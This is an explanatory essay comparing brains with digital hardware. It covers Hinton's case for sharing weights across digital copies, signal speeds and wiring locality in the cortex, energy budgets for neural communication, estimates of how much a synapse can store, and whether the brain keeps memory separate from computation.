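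Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the learning methods behind modern neural networks, ran into the memory problem as a student in the early 1970s. In a 2024 interview with the University of Edinburgh, he recalled being told that neural networks were no good because they couldn't handle recursion, in which a procedure calls itself to do part of its task. Hinton thought a network should use the same neurons and weights for the inner task as for the outer one. Otherwise, a task nested five levels deep would need five copies of everything, which seemed to him "biologically crazy".

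Hinton's solution was a fast, temporary memory that stored the state of the outer task while the neurons worked on the inner one. The program could draw a capital I by drawing a T, retrieving the fact that it was partway through an I, and adding the bottom stroke. So a brain-like network can reuse its weights without copying them, but it has to do the jobs one after another. A computer can do that too, or it can copy the weights and do many jobs at once.

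### Copying what a network has learned

The ability to copy weights matters even more between machines. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, contrasts digital computers with what Hinton calls mortal computation. Manufacturers make digital chips precisely enough that the same weights give the same results on any of them, but the chips use a lot of energy. An analog machine could use much less by exploiting the quirks of its own components, but its weights would then suit only that machine, and what it had learned would be lost when the hardware failed. Brains fit the description of mortal computation in *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), a paper on a learning method that might suit such hardware: a system in which software and hardware are no longer clearly separate.

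An old analog machine could still teach a young one by having it imitate the old machine's outputs, but Hinton compares this to education, which is slow and painful. Digital copies have a quicker method. Suppose N copies of a network start with the same weights w and each studies different data. Copy number i works out a gradient gᵢ, a list of numbers showing how its errors would change if each weight changed slightly. Every copy then makes the same adjustment:

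new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Because the copies started out identical, a given weight has the same function in all of them. If each copy processes the same amount of data, the average gradient equals the gradient one machine would have calculated from all the data. After the update the copies are identical again. Two people couldn't share learning this way even if a surgeon could read and adjust every synapse, because a synapse in one brain has no exact counterpart in the other.

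In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, a podcast excerpt on CEOInterviews, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their changes. If a sentence carries about 100 bits, that equals ten billion sentences, which would take a person speaking one every five seconds about 1,600 years to say. A data-centre link running at 400 gigabits per second could send a trillion bits in 2.5 seconds. Gradients more usually use 16 bits per weight than one, which would raise the time to 40 seconds. However, large systems divide the work among many links.

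Hinton's abstract for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture calls digital copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". This is hard to assess because bits aren't a good measure of knowledge. Much of a gradient is noise from the particular examples a copy saw. If the copies draw their examples independently, averaging a thousand gradients reduces the random error by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. A short sentence can teach a listener a great deal by building on what they already know. Still, the copies can share the work of reading far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and human brains have no comparable way to combine what they learn.

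Hinton changed his mind about brains in early 2023. In an October 2025 interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post, he described trying to make neural networks analog and realising that digital ones were "just a better form of computation than us" because they "can share better".

The argument counts against analog hardware more than against locality. To share weights, machines must be able to read them out exactly and get the same results from them on other hardware. A digital chip with arithmetic units beside its memory cells could do both. It would keep its weights close to where it uses them, as the cortex does, and could still copy them to other chips.

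### Whether short wiring is a merit in itself

These advantages suggest that the cortex's short connections are an adaptation to wires that are slow and use a lot of space and energy. If signals between neurons were instant and the wires took up no space or energy, neurons would have no need to be close together. An engineer with fast links and switches might therefore see the cortex's layout as a workaround for a problem that computers don't have.

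But computers have a version of the same problem. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell compares how far a signal travels in one step of each system. The fastest axons carry spikes at 100 metres per second and the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times per second, so a spike travels ten centimetres per step. A signal in a computer travels at about half the speed of light, so it covers 15 centimetres in one cycle of a one-gigahertz clock. The distances are similar because the computer's signals are over a million times faster, but it also takes about a million times as many steps per second.

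The result depends a good deal on the figures used. Bostrom assumes that neurons fire at most 200 times per second and that processors run at two gigahertz. With those numbers, the brain's signals travel nearly six times as far per step as the computer's.

| System | Signal speed | Time per step | Distance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, Cannell's figures | 100 m/s | 1 ms | 10 cm |
| Brain, Bostrom's figures | 120 m/s | 5 ms | 60 cm |
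| Computer, Cannell's figures | half the speed of light | 1 ns | 15 cm |
| Computer, Bostrom's figures | 70% of the speed of light | 0.5 ns | 10.5 cm |
| Thin wire on a chip, with amplifiers | about 3% of the speed of light | 1 ns | about 1 cm |

The last row is there because signals in the thin wires on a chip are much slower than signals in cables. A thin wire has a high resistance, so charging it takes time. The delay is roughly

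t = 0.4 × R × C,

where R is the wire's resistance and C its capacitance. Both grow with length, so a wire ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to charge. With plausible values of 1,000 ohms and 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, a signal takes 80 picoseconds to travel one millimetre but eight nanoseconds to travel ten. Chip designers avoid most of this delay by breaking long wires into short sections with amplifiers between them, and the signal then covers about a centimetre per nanosecond. That is still 100,000 times faster than the fastest axon. But an H100 is nearly three centimetres across and runs at about 1.7 gigahertz, so a signal needs around five clock cycles to cross it. By Cannell's measure, such a chip has worse internal wiring than a brain.

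A clock cycle may be the wrong unit for a neural network, though, because the network takes far more than one cycle to do anything useful. A signal in a fibre could travel nearly 5,000 kilometres in the 24 milliseconds that an H100 needs to read its whole memory, while the fastest axons could carry a signal only a few tens of metres in the few hundred milliseconds of a tennis return. The computer is therefore far ahead in how far a signal can travel during a useful operation, and a large network that has to read all its weights from memory is limited much more by bandwidth than by signal speed.

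The computer also keeps its advantage in absolute speed under Cannell's comparison. If a brain and a computer need the same number of steps for a task, the computer will finish long before the brain does. The comparison does explain why faster neurons alone would have been of limited use. Cannell estimates that even at the brain's very low voltages, transistors could switch about a million times per second. If neurons could switch that fast but axons stayed as they are, a spike would travel only a tenth of a millimetre per step, and most of the brain would be waiting for signals.

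Short connections therefore compensate for slow wires, but so do the caches and registers in a computer. Any system benefits from keeping data close when its wires can't deliver data as fast as its parts can use it. Fast signals also don't reduce the energy needed to move weights.

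## How local, fast and costly cortical communication is

Both arguments assume that the cortex's connections are mostly short and its signals slow. Measurements generally support this, though whether most connections count as short depends heavily on the cutoff. Signals between cortical areas travel far more slowly than the 100 or 120 metres per second that Cannell and Bostrom used. The energy figures are the least settled, because published estimates of how much energy the cortex spends on communication relative to computation differ by a factor of more than 30.

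### How much of the wiring is local

People who build computer models of the cortex often assume that 55 to 75% of its synapses are local. In *Gaussian and exponential lateral connectivity on distributed spiking neural network simulation*, Pastorelli, Paolucci and colleagues (2018) credit this estimate to a mouse study by Almut Schüz and colleagues, *Quantitative aspects of corticocortical connections* (2006). Schüz and colleagues injected a tracer, which spreads along axons to their tips, into one small patch of each animal's cortex and mapped where the marked axons ended. The largest field of endings always surrounded the injection site and extended over neighbouring areas, so "local" in this sense includes a good deal of the surrounding cortex.

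Pastorelli and colleagues use a much narrower definition of "local" in their model. They arrange neurons in columns spaced 100 micrometres apart, with 1,240 cells in each, and count a synapse as local only if it joins two cells in the same column. In one version, the chance of a connection between columns falls quickly with distance, and about 80% of synapses are local. In the other, it falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 290 micrometres, which is closer to what experimenters have measured in rats, and 41% of synapses are local. The paper cites a local share of only about 25% for some layers of rat cortex.

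Researchers who study monkeys usually inject a tracer that travels backwards up the axons, then count the marked cells to see where an area's inputs come from. *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex* (Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues, 2017) uses such counts for nine areas of macaque cortex. On average, 79% of the marked neurons lay inside the injected area, and the share was about the same in all nine. To convert this into a share of synapses, the paper's model assumes that every neuron, near or far, makes the same number of synapses in the target area.

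| Tissue or model | What counts as local | Local share |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | The region around the injection site | 55–75% of synapses |
| Short-range model | The same 100-micrometre column | About 80% of synapses |
| Longer-range model | The same 100-micrometre column | About 41% of synapses |
| Macaque cortex | The same cortical area | 79% of input neurons |

The largest visual area in the macaque is several centimetres across, wider than a GPU, so the macaque figure may not be the strongest evidence for locality, even though it looks that way. The figures agree better when locality is measured by distance. In the upper layers of mouse visual cortex, the chance that two neurons connect falls from 50–80% for immediate neighbours to 0–15% at half a millimetre, according to measurements cited in *The Capacity for Correlated Semantic Memories in the Cortex*.

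Over longer distances, Ercsey-Ravasz, Markov and colleagues (2013) found that the number of connections in macaque cortex falls exponentially with their length *d*:

N(d) ∝ e^(−λd)

Their λ was about 0.19 per millimetre, so the number of connections halves with roughly every 3.7 millimetres of length, and connections 40 millimetres long are about 2,000 times rarer than the shortest ones. This rule describes the average, and some pairs of areas have far stronger links than others. *The Mouse Cortical Connectome, Characterized by an Ultra-Dense Cortical Graph* reports that link strengths in the mouse span five orders of magnitude.

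The rare long connections still take up a lot of room, and their share of the brain grows with brain size. Hofman (2014) compared monkeys, apes and humans in *Evolution of the human brain* and found that grey matter grows almost in proportion to brain volume (as volume to the power 0.985), while white matter grows as volume to the power 1.24. A brain ten times as large therefore has about ten times as much grey matter and about 17 times as much white matter. White matter makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans.

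A rough calculation explains most of this. Suppose the number of neurons grows in proportion to brain volume V, and long axons lengthen in proportion to the brain's width, V^(1/3). If a fixed share of neurons had long axons, white matter would grow as V^(4/3), or V^1.33, which is faster than Hofman's measurements show. The *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* instead uses a rule in which the share of neurons with long-distance connections scales as the total number of neurons to the power −0.16. This lowers the exponent to 1.17, a little below the measured 1.24. Thicker axons could make up the difference, since the average diameter of white-matter axons increases slightly with brain size (Karbowski 2014, *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*).

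So larger brains have a higher proportion of local connections, but they also devote more of their volume to long-distance wiring. Hofman predicts that white matter would fill about half of a 3,000 cubic centimetre primate brain, and argues that brains stop gaining processing capacity at around 3,500 cubic centimetres. The second figure extrapolates well beyond any living primate, so it shouldn't be given much weight, but the trend behind it is well supported.

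### Whether columns are real units

To copy the cortex's locality in a chip, designers would need to know how big a local unit is. The column is the obvious candidate for a tile with its own memory and processors, but Karbowski gives column widths from 200 to 1,000 micrometres and notes that columns have no universal definition. The visual cortex of many mammals also has patches 200 to 500 micrometres wide that show up under staining, but small rodents lack them.

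Horton and Adams made the best-known case against columns in *The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005). Much of it concerns ocular dominance columns, strips of visual cortex whose cells respond mainly to one eye. Only some species have them, and they can vary greatly between members of one species and even between parts of one animal's visual cortex. Nobody had found a visual ability that depended on them. Horton and Adams concluded that the column had failed as a unifying principle of cortical function.

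The argument is strong against the idea that every cortex must compute with columns, but columns could still be useful because they might save wire. If neurons with similar responses need to exchange many signals, placing them together shortens their connections. Budd and Kisvárday cite strong claims that this principle alone explains the wiring beneath the maps of responses in the cortex. An animal with a small brain would gain less from this because its neurons are already close together. On this account, columns are a layout found in some brains and not a unit of computation.

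Some columns are also much clearer than others. In the part of rodent cortex that handles touch from the whiskers, each whisker has its own visible cluster of cells, called a barrel. Hofman treats columns as building blocks that evolution multiplied as the cortex expanded, but accepts that they vary in size and number of neurons. He also accepts that comparisons between areas and species cast doubt on the idea that a single module is repeated throughout the cortex in all species.

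Recent maps of individual synapses support the view that wiring can be highly specific without columns. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses and recordings of many of the same neurons' responses to videos. Ding and colleagues used these data in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) and found that neurons with similar responses connect more often than their positions alone would predict, both within and between areas. Yet in mouse visual cortex, neurons that respond most to edges at different angles are mixed together rather than sorted into columns.

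The case for locality depends only on connections becoming less common with distance, which every method finds, and not on the cortex being divided into columns. But the lack of a natural unit makes the cortex harder to copy. In the longer-range model, most synapses connect neurons in different 100-micrometre columns, so a chip that treated each column as a self-contained tile would have to send most synaptic signals between tiles.

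### How long signals take

Axons within grey matter are 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres thick, and Karbowski notes that this limits their speed. They have no myelin and typically carry spikes at a few tenths of a metre per second. The thin myelinated axons of white matter mostly carry them at between one and ten metres per second. Thick myelinated fibres, many of them in the spinal cord and the nerves of the limbs, reach speeds near 100 metres per second.

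Thickening the slow axons would speed them up, but it would take a lot of space. In axons without myelin, speed rises only with the square root of diameter (*Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*), so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and 16 times the volume. An axon 0.3 micrometres thick that carries spikes at 0.3 metres per second would have to be about 50 micrometres thick to reach four metres per second. Axons with myelin can reach that speed in far less space, because their speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter.

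The best measurements in living people come from epilepsy patients. Doctors planning surgery place electrodes in the brain, send a short electrical pulse through one and record the responses elsewhere. Lemaréchal and colleagues, in *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays* (2022), analysed such recordings from 780 patients, using a model to separate the time spent in axons from that spent in synapses at either end. Among patients over 15, the median axonal delay between cortical regions was 10.2 milliseconds and the median speed was 3.9 metres per second. Only 16% of the delays exceeded 20 milliseconds.

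These patients don't have typical brains, and the delays are only as accurate as the model used to extract them. But the speed is well within the range expected for thin myelinated axons. Van Blooijs and colleagues (2023) made similar recordings in 74 patients and found that delays keep getting shorter until at least the age of 30, so communication in the human brain keeps getting faster long after the brain stops growing.

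The delay over a path of length *L* is simply L divided by the speed. For ten centimetres, a plausible distance between the front and back of one hemisphere, it ranges from a millisecond to a third of a second:

| Kind of axon | Speed | Delay over 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Thin, without myelin | 0.3 m/s | 333 ms |
| Slow white-matter axon | 1 m/s | 100 ms |
| Median between human cortical areas | 3.9 m/s | 26 ms |
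| Faster white-matter axon | 10 m/s | 10 ms |
| Among the fastest in the body | 100 m/s | 1 ms |

The first row is hypothetical because no grey-matter axon runs for ten centimetres. But some run for eight millimetres, and a signal moving at 0.3 metres per second takes 27 milliseconds to cover that distance, as long as a signal typically takes to travel ten centimetres through white matter. Signals can therefore take longer to travel between two neurons in the same area than between two in different lobes. It would be a mistake to copy the cortex's layout on the assumption that nearby neurons always communicate quickly.

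Cannell's figure for the brain is ten centimetres per step, but at the median speed a spike travels only four millimetres per step. It then needs 38 steps to cross a 15-centimetre brain, while a signal needs about five to cross an H100. If a neuron's step lasts five milliseconds, as Bostrom assumed, the spike needs about eight steps, which is closer to the chip's figure. By this measure, the brain's wiring no longer looks better than the chip's.

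Budd and Kisvárday stress that a neuron also takes time to add up its inputs, and that this time is mostly of the same order of magnitude as the delay in axons. If each 10-millisecond trip comes with another 10 milliseconds of processing, two areas can exchange messages in both directions only about seven times during a 300-millisecond tennis return, so the cortex can't rely on a long series of exchanges between distant areas in that time.

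In *Time is of the essence* (1994), Ringo and colleagues conjectured that the two hemispheres of large brains specialise because the links between them are slow. At 3.9 metres per second, a round trip along a ten-centimetre path between the hemispheres takes 51 milliseconds, not counting processing time. A task that needs many quick exchanges would finish sooner if one hemisphere did all of it, so learning or evolution might place such tasks, including speech, in one hemisphere.

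The idea is plausible but hard to test, since large brains differ from small ones in many other ways. Slow links can't be the only cause of specialisation, because some fish and birds with tiny brains also use their two sides differently. But if the idea is even partly right, slow communication has affected where functions are located in the human brain, as well as how long they take.

### How much energy communication takes

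The neuroscientists William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimate that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, 35 times as much (*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, PNAS, 2021). These are watts of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, so they don't add up to the 20 watts of glucose that people usually quote for the whole brain.

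The ratio depends on what counts as computing. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston, 2013) describes computation as transforming information and communication as moving it from a source to a receiver. For Levy and Calvert, a neuron computes when it combines its synaptic inputs on the way to firing, and communicates when it sends the resulting spike along the axon and releases transmitter at the far end. The commentary *Brain power* describes this as a functional accounting, whereas earlier budgets divided energy among the parts and processes of the cell.

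Those earlier budgets are very different. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, estimated that 50% of the signalling energy in rat cortex goes to the receiving side of synapses, where cells pump out the ions that each signal lets in. Spikes take 21%, keeping neurons at their resting voltage 20%, and releasing and recycling transmitter 9%.

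*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) had the order reversed, with 47% for spikes and 34% for the receiving side of synapses. It relied on old measurements of the squid giant axon, in which sodium flows in while potassium flows out, so the cell takes in four times as much sodium as a spike needs. Later recordings from mammalian cortex found an excess of only 24%. Making this correction alone, by multiplying the 47% by 1.24/4, lowers spikes to about 22% of the new total and raises the receiving side to 50%, almost exactly the 2012 result.

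Different definitions explain only a small part of the gap between these budgets and the factor of 35. If everything in the 2012 budget except the receiving side of synapses counts as communication, the ratio is 50 to 50, or one. With the 2001 figures, it's about two.

The ratio also depends on the firing rate. Howarth and colleagues assumed four spikes per second, but *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) calculates that a rate above about three would use more energy than the human brain consumes. At one spike per second, synapses and spikes use three quarters less energy while resting energy stays the same, which raises the ratio to 2.2. The 2012 budget also leaves out white matter. If white matter used as much energy as all the grey matter, which is a generous assumption, and all of it went to communication, the ratio would reach 5.4.

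That still leaves a factor of more than six, which must come mostly from different estimates of the individual costs, such as how often a spike releases transmitter and how much current each release lets into the receiving cell. The estimate for computation had halved in a year, while the estimate for communication hardly changed. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) originally gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20.

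The factor of 35 is therefore too uncertain to use as a constant of the brain. Communication takes 30% to 97% of the cortex's signalling energy, depending on the energy budget and on how one classifies the energy used to maintain the resting voltage. Even 30% is a large share for an organ that already keeps its synaptic strengths in place and sends only activations.

The gap between the energy used for communication and for computation is larger in chips than in cortex. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much. Even if each fetched number were reused 100 times, fetching would still take more than 600 times as much energy as adding.

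This doesn't by itself show that the brain communicates more efficiently, because a system can also get a low ratio by computing inefficiently. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation uses 10⁸ times more energy per bit than the physical ideal. To compare the wires themselves, we need to know how much energy they use per centimetre.

### Whether brains and chips face the same constraint

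Any network that has to fit into physical space must trade the length of its wires against the time its messages take. Budd and Kisvárday illustrate this with 80 points that all have to connect to a central one. The shortest possible wiring is a branching tree in which many points reach the centre only by a roundabout route. The fastest is a star with a separate wire to each point, which uses far more wire. Between these extremes, they minimise

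total cost = wire length + β × path length,

where β sets how much delay matters. As β rises from zero, paths get steadily shorter while the amount of wire grows slowly. Past about 0.8, the wire needed increases sharply. A network can therefore get much of the possible speed for a modest amount of extra wire, and Budd and Kisvárday argue that the branching of individual neurons and the layout of the large tracts both follow this compromise. For the circuits in between, they found too little data to tell.

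The long horizontal axons in the visual cortex fit the same pattern. They reach two or three millimetres, while ordinary local connections stay within about one. *Species-specific wiring of cortical circuits for small-world networks* argues that links that use so many resources would be a disadvantage unless they did something important, though their exact function is still unclear. In a network where most links are short, a few long ones do reduce the number of steps between distant cells.

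Chip designers know a similar regularity as Rent's rule, after the IBM engineer E. F. Rent. If a block of a circuit contains *g* components, the number of wires that cross its boundary is roughly

T = t × g^p,

where *t* is the number of connections per component and *p* is the Rent exponent. With four connections per component, a block of 10,000 components has 400 external wires if p is 0.5, but 4,000 if p is 0.75. A lower exponent means that more of the communication stays inside the block.

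The exponent p also shows whether the wires will fit. The edge of a flat block grows as g^0.5 and the surface of a solid block as g^0.67. If p is higher than the exponent for the block's shape, large blocks need more links than their boundaries can easily hold, and the designer has to make room with longer wires or wider gaps. The shortage of links between a flat memory chip and its processor is one example of this problem.

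In *Efficient physical embedding of topologically complex information processing networks in brains and computer circuits* (2010), Bassett and colleagues tested Rent's rule on a computer chip, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and maps of human brain connections from MRI scans. All three followed the rule, with exponents higher than their physical dimensions alone would give. None used the least wire possible, but all used fairly little. The human exponent also predicted how quickly white matter grows relative to grey matter across mammals, which is a good sign that the rule captures something real about brains.

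A point on an MRI map stands for a region containing millions of neurons, so the human result describes the wiring between regions and can't reveal much about the circuits within them. Two networks can also share an exponent even if one has far better wires. Still, Laughlin and Sejnowski also conclude in *Communication in Neuronal Networks* that cortical and electronic networks have similar design principles, and it would be odd for evolution and engineers to reach the same compromise if wiring constrained only one of them.

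The energy used by an axon can be worked out with the method that Howarth and colleagues used. A centimetre of axon 0.3 micrometres thick has about 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ square centimetres of membrane, which stores roughly a microfarad per square centimetre. Changing its voltage by 0.1 volts takes about 59 million sodium ions, or 73 million with the 24% excess. The cell uses one ATP molecule to pump out every three ions. At the 10⁻¹⁹ joules per molecule used in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, the result is

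73 million ÷ 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ J ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹² J per spike per centimetre.

The same essay quotes a much higher figure of five nanojoules per centimetre for axons without myelin. That can't apply to the cortex, because if each of its 16 billion neurons had just one centimetre of such axon and fired once a second, the axons would use 80 watts. The figure fits a squid's giant axon, which is about half a millimetre thick.

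Byrnes and Cannell estimate that a wire on a chip uses 0.1 to 1 picojoules to send a bit one centimetre, and that a thin axon uses 2.4 picojoules to send a spike the same distance. The axon uses somewhat more energy, though a spike can carry more than one bit through its timing. Myelinated axons use less. Ralph Merkle estimated in 1989 that a spike uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules at each gap in the myelin. If the gaps are a tenth of a millimetre apart, that is 0.5 picojoules per centimetre, about the same as a wire on a chip.

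Axons are therefore no more efficient than copper over the same distance. The cortex saves energy by keeping its weights in place, firing rarely and making most of its connections short. Engineers could in principle do all of this in silicon, so these measurements suggest that brains and chips face the same constraint and that the cortex has adapted to it more fully.

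## Whether memory and computation really coincide in brains

The brain saves energy partly by leaving its weights in place, and people often make the stronger claim that it has no separate memory. The neuroscientist Tianming Yang, in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026), argues that this is true of the networks for perception and movement, where the synapses that store what an animal has learned also apply it. But Yang thinks that language, planning and other symbolic thinking depend on keeping storage and processing separate.

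### How a synapse stores and changes its strength

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny knobs that stick out from the receiving dendrite. A synapse's strength depends mainly on how readily the sending side releases neurotransmitter and how many receptors the receiving side has. These physical properties hold the synapse's memory in place between spikes, so when a spike arrives, the memory is read and used in one step.

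The synapse can also update its memory on the spot. In the simplest model, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, the strength *w* changes by

Δw = η × x × y,

where x is the sending neuron's activity, y is the receiving neuron's activity and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The synapse touches both neurons, so it has access to x and y without any message from further away. In real spines, calcium flows in during activity, and an enzyme called CaMKII adds up the calcium signals over minutes to hours before the spine changes size.

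### How much a synapse can hold

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated a synapse's storage capacity from the sizes of dendritic spines, which closely track synaptic strength. They reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images. In a few places, one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had the same history of activity, so they should have had the same strength. Any difference in their size would show how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

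The differences were small. Across 17 such pairs from three rats, the typical standard deviation within a pair was 8.3% of the pair's average size. Synapses from one axon onto different dendrites matched no better than random pairs. The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest, so the next step was to ask how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range. If an observer should be able to assign a spine to the right size 69% of the time, each size has to be about 17% larger than the last, which gives

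ln 60 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26 sizes, and log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, multiplies 4.7 bits per synapse by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and gets 59 to 590 terabytes for the whole human brain. Cannell's figure of 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, falls within this range.

The calculation counts the sizes that someone with an electron microscope could tell apart. It doesn't measure how much a person remembers, or how much a neuron can learn about a synapse from its signals. Because release is probabilistic, a single spike carries very little information about the synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse with a 10% chance of release would need to average over 1,306 spikes to reach the precision they observed, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. A synapse with a 50% chance would need 145 spikes.

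Multiplying by the number of synapses also assumes that rat hippocampus is typical of the whole human brain and that synapses' strengths are independent of each other. If they are correlated, the total is smaller. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) notes that there is a well-established theory for the information in neurons' firing but none for the information in their connections, and starts to build one using simple model networks.

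On the other hand, the figure leaves out the information in the wiring. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a brain can also store information through where it grows synapses. Growing a synapse onto one of 1,000 possible targets could store up to ten bits, twice as much as the synapse's strength. But that is an upper limit for an ideal observer, and a network of noisy neurons may retrieve much less.

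Later studies mostly give lower figures for the information stored in synaptic strength. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, re-examined the same block of hippocampus by sorting all the spines into non-overlapping size classes. They found 24 classes, which could hold 4.59 bits if all were equally common and 4.1 bits at their observed frequencies. They also showed that the earlier method was more sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large spine from another dataset would have raised its count from 26 sizes to 39, but raised the new count only from 24 to 25. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used published data from many mammals and brain regions to estimate two to three bits per spine from volume or surface area.

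The most serious doubt comes from a study of mouse visual cortex. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, mapped the connections among 334 neurons of one type. In 160 cases, one neuron made two synapses on another. Synapse sizes were best described as either small or large, plus some continuous variation. In about 82% of pairs, both synapses were small or both were large, but the continuous variation in one was unrelated to that in the other. The finer differences could therefore be mostly random drift, in which case experience would set at most one bit per synapse.

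| Estimate | Tissue | Bits per synapse | Total for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | Rat hippocampus | 4.7 | 59–590 terabytes |
| Samavat and colleagues | The same block | 4.1–4.59 | 51–574 terabytes |
| Karbowski and Urban | Many mammals and regions | 2–3 | 25–375 terabytes |
| Dorkenwald and colleagues, shared part only | Mouse visual cortex | At most 1 | At most 12.5–125 terabytes |

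The first and last rows may both be right, because nearby synapses may share local signals that distant ones don't. The hippocampal pairs sat within a few micrometres of each other, while half of the cortical pairs were more than 46 micrometres apart. The two-state pattern also disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues looked at a broader mix of synapses. Still, 4.7 bits seems more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of how much information experience stores in the strength of a typical synapse.

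### Where the brain separates storage from use

A brain could store every synaptic strength at its own synapse and still have a separate memory, if one region stored information that another region used. The best evidence for such a separation comes from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that people need to form new memories of events.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, propose that the hippocampus mainly stores addresses, which they call keys, while the cortex stores the content, which they call values. To recall something, the brain compares a cue with the stored keys and activates the matching values:

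recalled content = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_Nv_N

Here vₙ is the content of memory *n*, and aₙ measures how closely the cue matches its key. Keys need to be easy to tell apart and values need to be accurate, which is hard to achieve with one representation.

Several findings fit this account. When someone recalls an event, the cortex repeats some of its activity from the original experience. Recall depends on this repetition, which in turn depends on the hippocampus. In an experiment by Winocur and colleagues, rats learned to expect a shock in a particular place. A day later they froze only there, but after a week they also froze in a different place. A brief return to the first place restored the distinction, except in rats with a damaged hippocampus. Those rats behaved as if they still had the content but had lost the means of finding the right memory. In food-storing birds, the hippocampus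 produced a distinct pattern of activity for each of more than 100 hiding places and repeated it when the bird went back.

When people forget something, they also seem to lose its address more than its content. In a study by Berens and colleagues, volunteers learned where words had appeared. Over time, they recalled fewer of the locations, but recalled those just as precisely. People can often say whether they know the answer to a trivia question before they can produce it.

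The division may be less clean than Gershman and colleagues propose, since they also describe a successful model in which the hippocampus holds both keys and values. Even if they are right, the brain uses its separate store differently from a computer. A computer copies a stored number to the processor, whereas the hippocampus sends spikes that prompt cortical neurons to recreate a pattern, and the synaptic strengths in both regions stay where they are.

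Over time, memories also come to depend on different regions, a process called consolidation. Damage to the hippocampus often destroys recent memories while sparing older ones, which suggests that the cortex gradually takes over. Researchers still dispute whether detailed memories of particular events ever become fully independent of the hippocampus. Either way, the cortex stays involved for a long time. Rao-Ruiz, Visser and colleagues (2021), in *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams*, report that the cortical neurons active during learning were still necessary for recall at least a month later. On the usual account, the hippocampus replays old patterns and the cortex learns them by changing its own synapses, rather than receiving a direct copy.

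Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher with a background in neuroscience, suggests a reason for brains to have more than one kind of memory. A brain learns from experiences one at a time, in whatever order they come, so new lessons can easily overwrite old ones. Millidge thinks brains deal with this partly through an elaborate hierarchy of memories and partly through synapses that change quickly and briefly. In the same essay, he also calls the separation of memory and processing a fundamental flaw of the von Neumann design. The two claims are compatible because a fast store that protects a slow one is useful even when neither has to send its weights anywhere.

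Working memory, which holds a phone number in mind long enough to dial it, is separate in another way. Neurons can hold the number by continuing to fire or through synaptic changes that fade within seconds, so storing it doesn't require a lasting change in synaptic strength. Gershman and colleagues discuss the idea that short-term memory contains pointers to long-term memories instead of copies of them. Short-term memory would then resemble a computer's registers when they hold addresses, which would explain why people can notice that something has changed without being able to say what.

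Attention also controls which stored information reaches which part of the brain. In Yang's theory, symbolic information from many areas converges on a common pathway that can perform only one operation at a time. This would explain why people can walk while listening to music but can't do two sums at once. The pathway sounds a lot like Backus's tube between processor and memory, although it carries thoughts rather than weights. The bottleneck is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Two sums might also interfere because they need the same neurons, which wouldn't require a central pathway.

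### Gallistel and King's challenge

A more radical objection, made by C. R. Gallistel and A. P. King in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), is that synaptic strengths are the wrong place to look for memory. The Brains Blog's *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) summarises their argument. Ants and bees find their way home by keeping a running total of the distances and directions they have travelled, which requires a memory they can write to and read from, as a computer does. Gallistel and King argue that neural networks have no such memory, so the brain probably stores information in molecules such as RNA.

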